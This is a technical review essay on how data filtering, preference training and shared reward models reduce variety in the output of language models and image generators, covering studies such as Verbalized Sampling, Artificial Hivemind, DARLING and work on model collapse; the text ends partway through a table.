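For GPT-3, its language model of 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell ordinary web pages from Wikipedia, books and pages recommended by users of the forum Reddit, then kept mostly web pages that resembled these approved sources. In 2022, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues examined this filter using articles from US high-school newspapers. The filter favored articles from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. The choice of approved sources was enough to cause this, even if nobody disliked rural students' writing. The filter's scores also did not match other reasonable standards of quality, such as factual accuracy or literary acclaim.

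Newer filters often start from a definition of quality. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes DCLM's filter, which selects text that resembles instructions. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) explains that the makers of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text, had the language model Llama 3 70B rate pages for educational value, then trained a small model to predict those ratings. Training on FineWeb-Edu improved a language model's results on exam-style tests. But a filter for educational value will probably drop good jokes and love letters, because they teach very little.

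Style also affects the scores. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) reformatted documents to look like Wikipedia. The FineWeb-Edu filter reversed its decision on about 7 percent of them and let in pages it would otherwise have rejected. The filter therefore selects partly for encyclopedic style. It is hard to tell how much this narrows a model's own writing, because later training changes the writing too.

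### Which stage removes variety

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the text in its training set. Developers usually train it next to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then train it on preferences using DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains the language model to raise a reward model's score. In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF gave less varied answers than models with supervised fine-tuning alone, but handled unfamiliar requests better.

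Most of the loss may occur before preference training, however. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model, continue poems. They measured variety as 1 minus the mean pairwise cosine similarity, written as a percentage. Variety was 45.4 percent for the base model, 20.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 percent after preference training with DPO. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for about 70 percent of the total loss, and DPO nearly halved the variety that remained. Some of the base model's variety may have come from rambling text that readers would not value.

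Other results differ on which training stage affects variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can make a model's output less or more varied than the text it imitates, depending on the model and the data.

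Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, measured how predictable short stories written by two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, were after each stage of training. They used a base model from the other family to calculate the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it. Supervised fine-tuning made OLMo-2's stories 9 percent less surprising and Zephyr's 25 percent less. Direct preference optimization (DPO) did not reduce the surprise further.

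But each family's own trained model scored the stories written after DPO as more familiar than those written before it. Part of this familiarity was specific to the family. Preference training may therefore give a model its own style, which would make its stories less varied without making them more like those of models from other families.

Average similarity can't show which ideas disappear. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) compared base and post-trained models from eight families. They asked for solutions to climate change in 64 wordings, 50 times each, and sorted the ideas into 48 topics. Post-trained models mentioned renewable energy much more often than base models did, and mentioned nuclear power, social and political change, and alternative economic systems less often. Four commercial models from early 2026 mostly followed the same pattern but mentioned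 nuclear power more.

The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high for the large post-trained models as for the small base models. If 10 percent of the small base models' answers mentioned it, for example, 83 percent of the large post-trained models' answers would, which is about 8 times the rate, not 45 times.

Some of the narrowing could be an improvement, since the prompts asked for the "best" or "most promising" solution and a model may have learned to give a sounder answer. The comparison also covers all of post-training, so it can't separate the effect of training on people's preferences from that of training on example answers.

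### Typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues propose a reason why preference training would narrow writing even when many answers are equally good. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters favor conventional wording. The researchers call this typicality bias. They measure how typical an answer is by the probability, $q$, that the reference model gives it, because a model trained on a huge amount of text gives common wording a high probability. The reward is then

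$$r = r_{\text{true}} + \alpha \ln q$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Reward training with a KL penalty multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. The bias contributes a factor of $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\ln q}$, which equals $q^{\alpha/\beta}$, so the new probability is

$$p = \frac{q^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}/\beta}}{Z}$$

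The bias makes the exponent greater than 1, so the more common of two equally good answers becomes even more common. Without the bias, their proportions would stay the same.

Suppose that when the reference model is prompted for a metaphor about time, it compares time to a river in 70 percent of its responses and to a thief in 30 percent, and that the two metaphors are equally good.

| $\alpha/\beta$ | Exponent | River | Thief |
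|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 4 | 5 | 99% | 1% |

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the thief keeps its 30 percent share only if 70 percent of unbiased raters would prefer it to the river.

To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model also had the higher helpfulness rating. It usually did, and the estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one about 54 to 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. GPT-4 had made the judgments in one of those datasets, so the pattern isn't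 limited to human raters.

Equally correct answers can differ in quality. Clear writing may also be easier for a model to predict, so part of the measured bias could be a justified preference for clarity.

The measured $\alpha$ also can't be used directly in the exponent, because the researchers estimated it from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average is the same as 0.0057 on the total. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the exponent is about 1.06 instead of 6.7. Even an exponent this close to 1 can matter in a long text, because differences in log probability add up over the tokens. If one of these answers has a log probability 0.4 higher per token, training would multiply its probability relative to the other's by about 10.

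### Asking for several answers

If post-training has made one answer dominate, a user can ask for several answers instead. In Verbalized Sampling, the user asks a model for five responses with a probability for each, and can also require every probability to be below 0.10.

In one example, three ordinary requests for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" all produced stories about a woman named Elara who vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, the stories were about a friend's farewell email, the last star going out and a DJ who collapsed mid-song.

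Zhang and colleagues report that the method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as ordinary requests did. In the Tulu experiment, it kept variety at about 30 percent after DPO, two-thirds of the base model's level. People also rated pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | Ordinary request | Request for five answers | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
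| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Most of the gain for jokes came from asking for five at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers together. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o's coverage was 93 percent with the plain request and 87 percent with Verbalized Sampling.

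Either way, the experiments show that models can still produce a wide variety of answers after post-training. But someone who asks for one story still gets the default, and smaller models sometimes write worse when asked for several answers with a probability for each.

### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured repetition within and across models. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and selected 100, checking that each had many possible answers. More than 70 models answered each selected request 50 times, and the main results cover 25 of the models.

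The average similarity among one model's 50 answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about wealth and success. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from different companies, shared phrases such as "sleek, without compromising" in advertisements for phone cases. The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight models on average.

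The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the 1,250 answers formed a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Jiang and colleagues don't establish why the models are alike. They suggest that developers may have used overlapping training data or trained on other models' output, so their results can't show that similar preference data was the cause.

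### Testing the Hivemind evidence

In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined these findings, using some of the original answers and 9,000 new ones. For the new set, 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote 50 metaphors about each of 12 subjects, including time.

The two groups were an artifact of plotting the answers in two dimensions. In the new data, flattening the embeddings to two dimensions kept only 25 to 41 percent of the variation among the answers. Three clustering methods that used many more dimensions found between 4 and 52 groups per subject, depending on the method. The researchers also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to.

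| Time compared to | New answers, 15 models | Original answers, 43 models |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| The second most common choice | 18.4% (sculptor) | 4.5% (thief) |
| A weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |

Some answers gave several metaphors, so they count more than once. The labels include many rare ideas, but one dominates, so the models don't look varied. Among new answers with a single metaphor, 85 percent used a river, and the effective number of metaphors was only 1.86. Time was also a favorable example for the original argument, because individual models varied less on it than on any of the other eleven subjects.

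The threshold of 0.8 is a bigger problem. Its only baseline was answers to unrelated requests, which have a median similarity of 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter baseline: pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The share above 0.8 was 20 percent when a language model sorted the ideas and 32 percent when a clustering method did.

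Jiang and colleagues reported that 61 percent of pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so the shared request does not explain all of the similarity. The evidence for similarity between models looks weaker by this standard, because the least similar pairs of models averaged 0.71, about the same as answers with different ideas.

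The finding that the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models also lacked a baseline. Eight is closer to the 1 expected if the most similar answers always came from a single model than to the roughly 22 expected if all 25 models' answers were thoroughly mixed.

Neither study measured how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. The metaphor of time as a river is ancient, and models may repeat it because people do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Their stricter comparison used only models' answers, so it could also hide some sameness. If models share a style that people don't, even the models' different ideas would look similar.

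The two papers also disagree about remedies. In the version that Schaeffer and colleagues quote, *Artificial Hivemind* found that the sampling method had a weak effect and so concluded that developers needed to change training. Another version has milder wording and treats training as one part of a wider solution.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a prompt could increase variety by some measures. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of the spread of embeddings more than tripled. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers that the labeling model could classify. But the labeling model failed to classify about twice as many answers, and the number of different ideas did not clearly increase. The researchers did not test the quality of the answers.

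The new data support the original finding that a single model repeats itself. The average similarity within a model was 0.805, in line with the original result, and both sets of models overwhelmingly compared time to a river. The studies don't establish that models are less varied than people or that training on ratings caused the repetition.

### Scores where people disagree

Jiang and colleagues also collected enough ratings to study disagreement. Twenty-five people scored each of 750 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 judged each of 500 pairs of answers. The researchers compared the averages with scores from six reward models and four language models acting as judges. The models' scores matched people's averages less well when raters disagreed or when the answers were similar in quality.

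Part of this decline comes from averaging. If raters spread evenly over a five-point scale, their average is 3, so the most divisive answers all have averages near the middle, leaving little variation for any scorer to predict. The mismatch still matters in training because a reward model may score one answer slightly higher than another that people as a group consider equally good, and GRPO can then amplify that difference.

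Developers also use language models in place of human raters, which could make the problem worse if models that write predictably also prefer predictable writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by having each OLMo-2 and Zephyr model judge 200 pairs of stories written by the other family's models. When the models were asked which story was better, no trained model's estimated preference for the more predictable one was even one percentage point stronger than its base model's, though the uncertainty allows an increase of up to about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

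Asking the models which story was more creative worked badly. One Zephyr model chose a scrambled version of a story's words over the original story 87 percent of the time. These models have only 7 billion parameters, so larger judges may behave differently. In these two families, post-training made the models' writing more predictable but had little or no effect on how much they favored predictable writing as judges.

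### Rewarding variety

If a reward for quality narrows a model's answers, adding variety to the reward should counteract it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, tested this with a method called DARLING. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a classifier trained on people's judgments groups the ones that mean the same thing. An answer's diversity, $d$, is the share of the other answers that differ from it. Its reward is the quality score multiplied by the diversity:

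$$r_{\text{DARLING}} = r \times d$$

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, each with a quality score of 9, and two make the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from only two of the other three jokes, so its reward is 6. The remaining two each differ from all three others and keep their 9. A unique but bad joke would earn little, because its quality score is low.

Li and colleagues further trained two Llama models that Meta had already post-trained, either with GRPO on quality alone or with DARLING. The table shows each model's average number of distinct answers per prompt in a variety test and the percentage of comparisons it won in a quality test judged by GPT-4o.

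| Further training | Distinct answers, 8B model | Wins, 8B model | Distinct answers, 70B model | Wins, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

Training on quality alone removed about 60 percent of the smaller model's distinct answers. This training used no example answers, so imitation can't explain the loss. The result is therefore stronger evidence that reward training narrows text than a comparison between a base model and a finished chatbot would be.

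After training with DARLING, both models gave more distinct answers and won more comparisons than before. When asked where to shop for a leather wallet, the larger model had recommended Amazon all four times before the training. Afterward, it recommended Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, with different reasons each time.

The test favors DARLING somewhat, because its classifier learned from the same human judgments as the one that counts distinct answers in the test. But DARLING also raised the share of distinct four-word sequences in the smaller model's answers, a measure that doesn't depend on a classifier, from 93.9 to 96.0 percent, while training on quality alone lowered it to 92.8 percent. DARLING also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the diversity term may not account for all of the improvement.

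DARLING compares an answer only with other answers from the same model, so it rewards within-model diversity but not across-model diversity.

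## Whether separate image generators grow alike, 2021 to 2026

A company can make its own generator more varied and still offer much the same pictures as its competitors. If companies all filter, reward and test their generators with the same taste models, their products could drift toward a common style. This argument is adapted from research on hiring, where many employers may screen applicants with the same software.

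### When everyone relies on the same judge

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that an unexpected event will make them all fail at once. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can also lead to worse decisions in ordinary conditions, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each decision-maker's own judgment.

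In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own judgment or a shared algorithm. The firms then hire in random order, each choosing its highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's ranking models, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. If that factor is 0.5 for a firm's own judgment and 0.46 for the algorithm, the firm puts the best candidate first 57 percent of the time and the algorithm does so 60 percent. The table shows the average value of one firm's hire.

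| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own judgment | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own judgment | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, each averages 6.18, slightly less than the 6.21 they would average by judging separately. When they judge separately, the second firm may notice someone the first overlooked. Both firms miss the best candidate 11.6 percent of the time if they judge separately and 12.7 percent if they share the algorithm.

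The loss in this example is under 1 percent, and Kleinberg and Raghavan give another in which it is about 4 percent. But sharing makes no difference in the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula from pairs to whole rankings. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there.

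Companies share parts of a system more often than the whole system. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether systems that share parts fail the same people. They divided the fraction of people whom every system failed by the fraction expected if the failures were independent. If two systems each fail 20 percent of people, independent failures would overlap for 4 percent. If the failures overlap for 8 percent, the ratio is 2.

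In tests on credit and census data, systems trained on the same examples generally had a higher ratio than systems trained on different examples from the same source. The two groups had nearly identical error rates, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

Sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects on shared failures. In a test on photographs of celebrities, classifiers trained from scratch shared more failures than classifiers built on CLIP. Among the CLIP classifiers, those that fitted a weighted sum to CLIP's output shared more failures than those that adjusted CLIP itself. The LAION predictor also uses a weighted sum of CLIP's output, so two predictors of that kind might share mistakes even if they learned from different raters.

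### What changes when the choice is a picture

Firms competing for candidates have to make different choices because two firms can't hire the same person. Nothing similar forces image generators to differ, so two of them can make the same picture.

In the hiring model, each candidate also has one true value, but the value of a picture depends on the viewer. A taste model can predict the average rating perfectly and still push every generator away from a style that a quarter of people prefer. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest that decision-makers with similar evaluations could overlook potential hit songs, and the same could happen to an unusual visual style.

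A user whose favorite style has become rare in every generator is much like a job applicant whom every employer rejects, except that the user can ask for the style. The harm is therefore greatest for people who rely on the defaults or whose generators handle unusual requests badly.

### Where developers reuse the same parts

Developers have documented reuse at several stages.

| What they share | Examples |
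|---|---|
| Filters | The LAION predictor selected pictures for Stable Diffusion, PixArt-Σ and MONET |
| Rewards | DanceFlux and several research versions of Flux learned from HPSv2.1 |
| Tests | Researchers report scores from the LAION predictor, HPSv2 and PickScore as results |
| Generated pictures | About 13 percent of MONET came from three other generators |
| Starting generators | DanceFlux and Krea's 2025 generator both began as versions of Flux |

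Whole training recipes can also spread between generators. *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) describes a generator trained with the public reward models HPSv2 and UnifiedReward. Its developers also took a reward for correct objects from Flow-GRPO and some of their prompts from open datasets.

Public leaderboards can connect generators more closely, because developers can train on votes as well as compete for them. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* comes largely from the company that runs the Arena leaderboard. The researchers trained a reward model on Arena votes, used prompts from Arena users to train two generators, and then entered those generators on the same leaderboard. FLUX.2 dev rose from 1,133 points to 1,202, and Ideogram 4 from 1,204 to 1,224. If many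 developers trained on Arena votes, a bias in those votes, such as the preference for attractive faces in the simulated leaderboard, could reach all their generators.

Captions are another possible link between image generators. Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* that developers trained DALL·E 3, Playground v3 and Qwen-Image partly on captions written by other models. Their classifier identified, with 99.7 percent accuracy, which of three models had written a caption. When they used the captions as prompts for an image generator, a second classifier matched the pictures to the model that wrote the captions only about 50 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by guessing.

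Most of a caption writer's style therefore disappeared when an existing generator made the image. But Tao and colleagues used the captions as prompts, not as training data. A generator trained on millions of captions from one model might pick up more of that model's tendencies, such as which details its captions include.

The list of reuse covers only what developers disclose. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024), a comparison of Stable Diffusion versions, found that only version 1.5 had public training data. Reuse could be more common than the list suggests, because companies rarely publish their filters and rewards. It could also matter less than the list suggests, because companies such as Baidu have built their own scorers. Even a complete list would show only that reuse could have made generators more alike.

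### Telling generators apart

Leading image generators still produce distinguishable pictures. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the open generators that held the top four places on Arena in June 2026: Qwen-Image-2512, HunyuanImage 3.0, FLUX.2 dev and HiDream-O1-Dev. Each made 4,000 pictures from the same prompts, which covered 1,000 kinds of object. The researchers trained a standard image classifier on pictures of 800 kinds, and it identified the correct generator for every picture of the other 200.

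People found this much harder. Each of 69 participants studied nine pictures from each of two generators, then sorted ten new ones by generator. They were right 62.61 percent of the time, while guessing would give 50 percent. A second group, told to look at style, texture and background, was right 71.64 percent of the time.

Peng and colleagues trained classifiers on one kind of information at a time to find out which kinds identify the generator that made an image. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

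| Information available | Correct generator |
|---|---|
| 38 measurements of texture | 99.76% |
| Surface colors without lighting | 99.75% |
| Distance of each point from the camera | 87.72% |
| Outlines of the objects | 59.50% |
| Written descriptions of the background | 71–72% |
| Written descriptions of the style | 66–69% |

Texture alone is almost enough to tell the generators apart, but a classifier trained on pictures reduced to four pixels was still right 85 percent of the time. Four pixels can't preserve texture, so the generators must also differ in overall color and light.

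Three vision-language models produced the written descriptions, which covered choices the prompts had left open. HiDream's backgrounds tended to have windows and brick, FLUX.2's were warm, HunyuanImage's were sunlit, and Qwen-Image's were dark and green. Qwen-Image also drew larger objects, while HunyuanImage used a wider field of view.

Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, found similar differences among 22 generators from eight companies. For each of 280 prompts, they averaged the embeddings of 30 pictures per generator, then matched new pictures to the nearest average. This identified the right generator 91 percent of the time, while guessing would succeed less than 5 percent of the time. Pictures from different generators usually differed more than pictures from the same one, so switching generators may change the result more than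 running the same prompt again.

### Why different generators can still converge

These results rule out the claim that leading generators have become identical, but the generators could still be converging. A classifier can tell two generators apart by a consistent difference even if that difference matters little to viewers. For example, if two generators always drew the same harbor from the same spot at sunset, and one added a faint grain, a classifier could separate them perfectly even though users would get the same subject, mood and composition from both.

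Generators can become easier to identify as they become more alike. Suppose the typical pictures from two generators are 10 units apart, and each generator's pictures vary by about 5 units around its typical one. If training reduces the distance to 6 and the variation to 1, the generators are closer together, but their pictures overlap less, so a classifier makes fewer mistakes.

Peng and colleagues also looked for resemblance by training a classifier on pictures from three generators and testing it on pictures from the fourth. It assigned 93 percent of HiDream's pictures to FLUX.2 and 77 percent of Qwen-Image's to HiDream. Because the classifier had to choose one of the three, the results show which generator was the nearest match, but not how close the match was or whether these generators were more alike than their predecessors.

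Prompts for abstract ideas are a better test of convergence in subject matter, because the generator has to choose what to draw. In *ACVA-Bench*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) gave six generators 150 Chinese words for abstract concepts, such as loyalty and freedom, and asked for three pictures of each. GPT Image 2 expressed the concepts best, but its pictures varied the least. It repeatedly drew wedding rings and hearts for marriage and a flying bird for freedom. Jiang and colleagues found that language models similarly tend to compare time to a river.

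Wang and colleagues separately measured how much the pictures differed and how much their central metaphors differed. In about 16 percent of the sets of three, the pictures looked relatively different but the metaphors varied little. This happened most often with NextStep-1.1, in 31 percent of its sets. Two generators could likewise use the same symbol in different colors and textures, and a texture classifier would miss the similarity.

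The study compares variety within each generator, so it doesn't show how often all six chose the same symbol. It also includes no drawings by people, who might choose wedding rings just as often. Some of the variety came from failed pictures, since NextStep-1.1 expressed the concept adequately in only 10 percent of its attempts.

Other generators do choose different symbols. For *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*, Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) built a system that searches for things one generator adds and another doesn't. PixArt was more likely than SDXL-Lightning to add flames when a prompt was about strong emotion, and wet streets when it was about loneliness. The researchers note that generators also have many associations in common. Their system looks only for differences, so it can't estimate how much the generators share.

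### Newer generators compared with older ones

If image generators are converging, newer ones should resemble one another more than older ones did. The available comparisons over time mostly measure how varied each generator's own images are.

*GRADE* (2024) compared 12 generators from three families and found low variety in all of them, with the larger models less varied. Many had default behaviors, defined as showing the same attribute at least 80 percent of the time. Generators that followed prompts less well were more varied, so larger models may be less varied partly because they make fewer mistakes.

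*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) tested fourteen generators by training image classifiers on their pictures and then testing the classifiers on real photographs. Newer generators made better-looking pictures but less useful training data, partly because their pictures covered a narrower range.

*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports more gender stereotyping in Stable Diffusion XL than in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but no steady trend across generations. Newer models also varied more in how they depicted men and women when the researchers reworded the prompt.

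Image generators can each produce less varied pictures without becoming more alike, because each could settle on different pictures. The studies would support convergence only if they showed the generators narrowing toward the same pictures.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies gives several generators the same reward and then measures whether they have become more alike. The Arena researchers came closest, training both FLUX.2 dev and Ideogram 4 with their own reward model and, separately, with PickScore. But their main results compare each trained generator with its original version rather than with the other generator.

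Their results suggest the starting generator matters. After training on a combination of rewards, FLUX.2 dev sometimes added garbled text or replaced a storybook style with photorealism. The researchers saw no clear signs of such problems in Ideogram 4, but they had added a reward for readable text to its training.

A direct test would begin with several generators that have different developers and training data. Researchers would train copies of each under different conditions.

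| Reward training | What it would help to test |
|---|---|
| None | How alike the generators already are |
| One taste model for every generator | Whether reusing a taste model brings them together |
| Separate taste models built from the same people's choices | Whether shared raters have the same effect |
| Separate taste models built from different people's choices | Whether different tastes keep them apart |
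| The same reward for readable text | Whether any shared reward training has this effect |

The formula for reward training gives a rough idea of what to expect. Suppose that, when asked for a town, one generator produces 50 percent photographs, 30 percent oil paintings and 20 percent cartoons, and another produces 20, 30 and 50 percent. Their shared reward is 1 for photographs, 0.5 for paintings and 0 for cartoons, and $\beta$ is 0.25. In the last row, the second generator has the opposite reward. The final column shows the effective number of styles in the pooled output divided by the average for one generator. It ranges from 1, when the generators are interchangeable, to 2, when they have nothing in common.

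| Training | First generator | Second generator | Across-model diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 / 30 / 20% | 20 / 30 / 50% | 1.07 |
| Same reward | 92 / 7 / 1% | 80 / 16 / 4% | 1.02 |
| Opposite rewards | 92 / 7 / 1% | 1 / 7 / 92% | 1.82 |

With the same reward, both generators end up producing mostly photographs. Diversity between the two falls only slightly because they already made the same three styles. With opposite rewards, each generator loses much of its variety, but the two become very different from each other. Measuring only the diversity within each generator would miss this contrast.

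The researchers would also need to control how long they trained each generator. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that very long training reduced diversity and made colors steadily more saturated. If one group of generators were trained for longer, its images might look more alike for that reason alone.

Generators could also become more alike because they make fewer mistakes. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) checks for this effect by measuring correct pictures separately. After training with Flow-GRPO, the average distance between pictures made from the same prompt fell from 0.36 to 0.24. Among correct pictures only, it fell from 0.34 to 0.24, so removing mistakes explained little of the drop. The same check would work for distances between generators.

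The experiment could train small add-ons to existing generators, as the Arena researchers did, instead of training large generators from scratch. When they trained FLUX.2 dev with PickScore and 1,000 prompts, a judging model preferred the trained version to the original 61.5 percent of the time, compared with 62.6 percent for 10,000 prompts.

Comparing the effects of shared taste models and shared raters would matter most to developers. If generators converge only when they use the same taste model, companies could avoid this by building their own. If generators converge just as much when they use separate taste models trained on the same raters' choices, companies would need to recruit raters with different tastes.

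## Repeated training on selected output, 2023 to 2026

A taste can also spread to generators that nobody trained on a reward. People publish the generated pictures they like, and developers use some of them to train the next generator. Over several rounds, small preferences can add up to a large loss of variety. How much variety survives depends on how people choose and on how much other work stays in the training set.

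### Losing rare works by chance

Generators can lose variety even when nobody chooses among their outputs. Model collapse is the decline of generators that learn from earlier generators' output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, explain why rare works disappear first. If one in 1,000 of a generator's pictures is a woodcut, and a developer trains the next generator on a random 1,000 of those pictures, there is a 37 percent chance that the next generator will have no woodcuts to learn from.

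This is neutral copying with an invention rate of zero. Eventually only one kind of picture remains, and each kind's chance of surviving equals its original share.

Shumailov and colleagues also trained a small language model on real text, then trained each later version on text from the one before. Later versions produced more text to which the first version assigned a high probability, along with some to which it assigned a very low one. When they kept a random 10 percent of the original text in every round, performance fell only slightly. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, so the process favored common wording even though nobody chose among finished texts.

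Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, ran similar tests on generators of faces and handwritten digits. Without selection, both quality and variety fell within five generations, and a faint cross-hatching on the faces grew stronger with each generation. They then adjusted a setting to keep the generators closer to their most typical outputs, which has much the same effect as picking the best pictures. With this change, quality held up better but variety fell faster.

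A simple version of their test replaces the generator with a bell curve. If each round draws its examples from a curve with 70 percent of the previous round's variance, the expected variance after five rounds is 17 percent of the original.

### Keeping the original works

In many early experiments, each generation's output replaced the previous training data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues instead kept the original data and added each new generation's output to it, and the models did not collapse.

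Some arithmetic shows why keeping everything helps. Imagine ten sets of 1,000 pictures, of which the first is real and each later one comes from a generator trained on what came before. Half the pictures should be photographs, but each set misses its target by a random amount, typically 1.6 percentage points. If each set replaces the last, these errors add up in full, and the typical error in the tenth set is about 5 points. If the developer keeps all the sets, the $n$th makes up only $1/n$ of the total. The variance is then the variance of one set multiplied by

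$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}$$

This sum never exceeds 1.65, so the typical error stays close to 2 points however many sets the developer adds.

The calculation covers only random errors. If every generator adds the same flaw, such as cross-hatching, the old pictures only dilute it. Alemohammad and colleagues found that a fixed set of real pictures only delayed the decline, while enough new real pictures in every generation prevented it.

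By 2026 researchers no longer assumed that training on generated work automatically causes collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarizes evidence that the outcome depends on how good the first model is, how much real data the developer keeps and how the size of the training set changes. But *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse.

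Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked for errors that grow without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which a model has collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. Keeping the original data in the training set can stop errors from growing without limit, but the model may still have collapsed by this stricter standard. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a 2024 result in which adding generated data to the original data produced a worse final model than using the original data alone.

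### When people choose what to keep

Gerstgrasser and colleagues left human selection to future work, although people select much of the generated output that ends up online. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Midjourney, a picture generator that offers four pictures for each prompt and lets users request a larger version of the one they like. The JourneyDB dataset contains only pictures that users enlarged this way.

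In one mathematical model of repeated training on selected output, a generator makes $K$ pictures and a user picks one. The chance of picking a picture with reward $r$ is proportional to $e^r$, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The next generator learns only from the selected pictures. If $K$ is very large, each round multiplies a style's share by a factor proportional to $e^r$, as a single round of reward training does when $\beta = 1$. Five rounds of selection then have the same effect as reward training with $\beta = 0.2$. The developer needs neither a reward model nor the rejected pictures, because users' choices have already changed the training set.

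Suppose two styles start out equally common and their rewards differ by 0.5, so that 62 percent of people prefer the first style in a direct comparison. If users choose from many pictures, each round multiplies the ratio of the first style to the second by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. The ratio grows more slowly if users choose from fewer pictures.

| Pictures to choose from | Shares after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Effective number after 5 rounds |
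|---|---|---|---|---|
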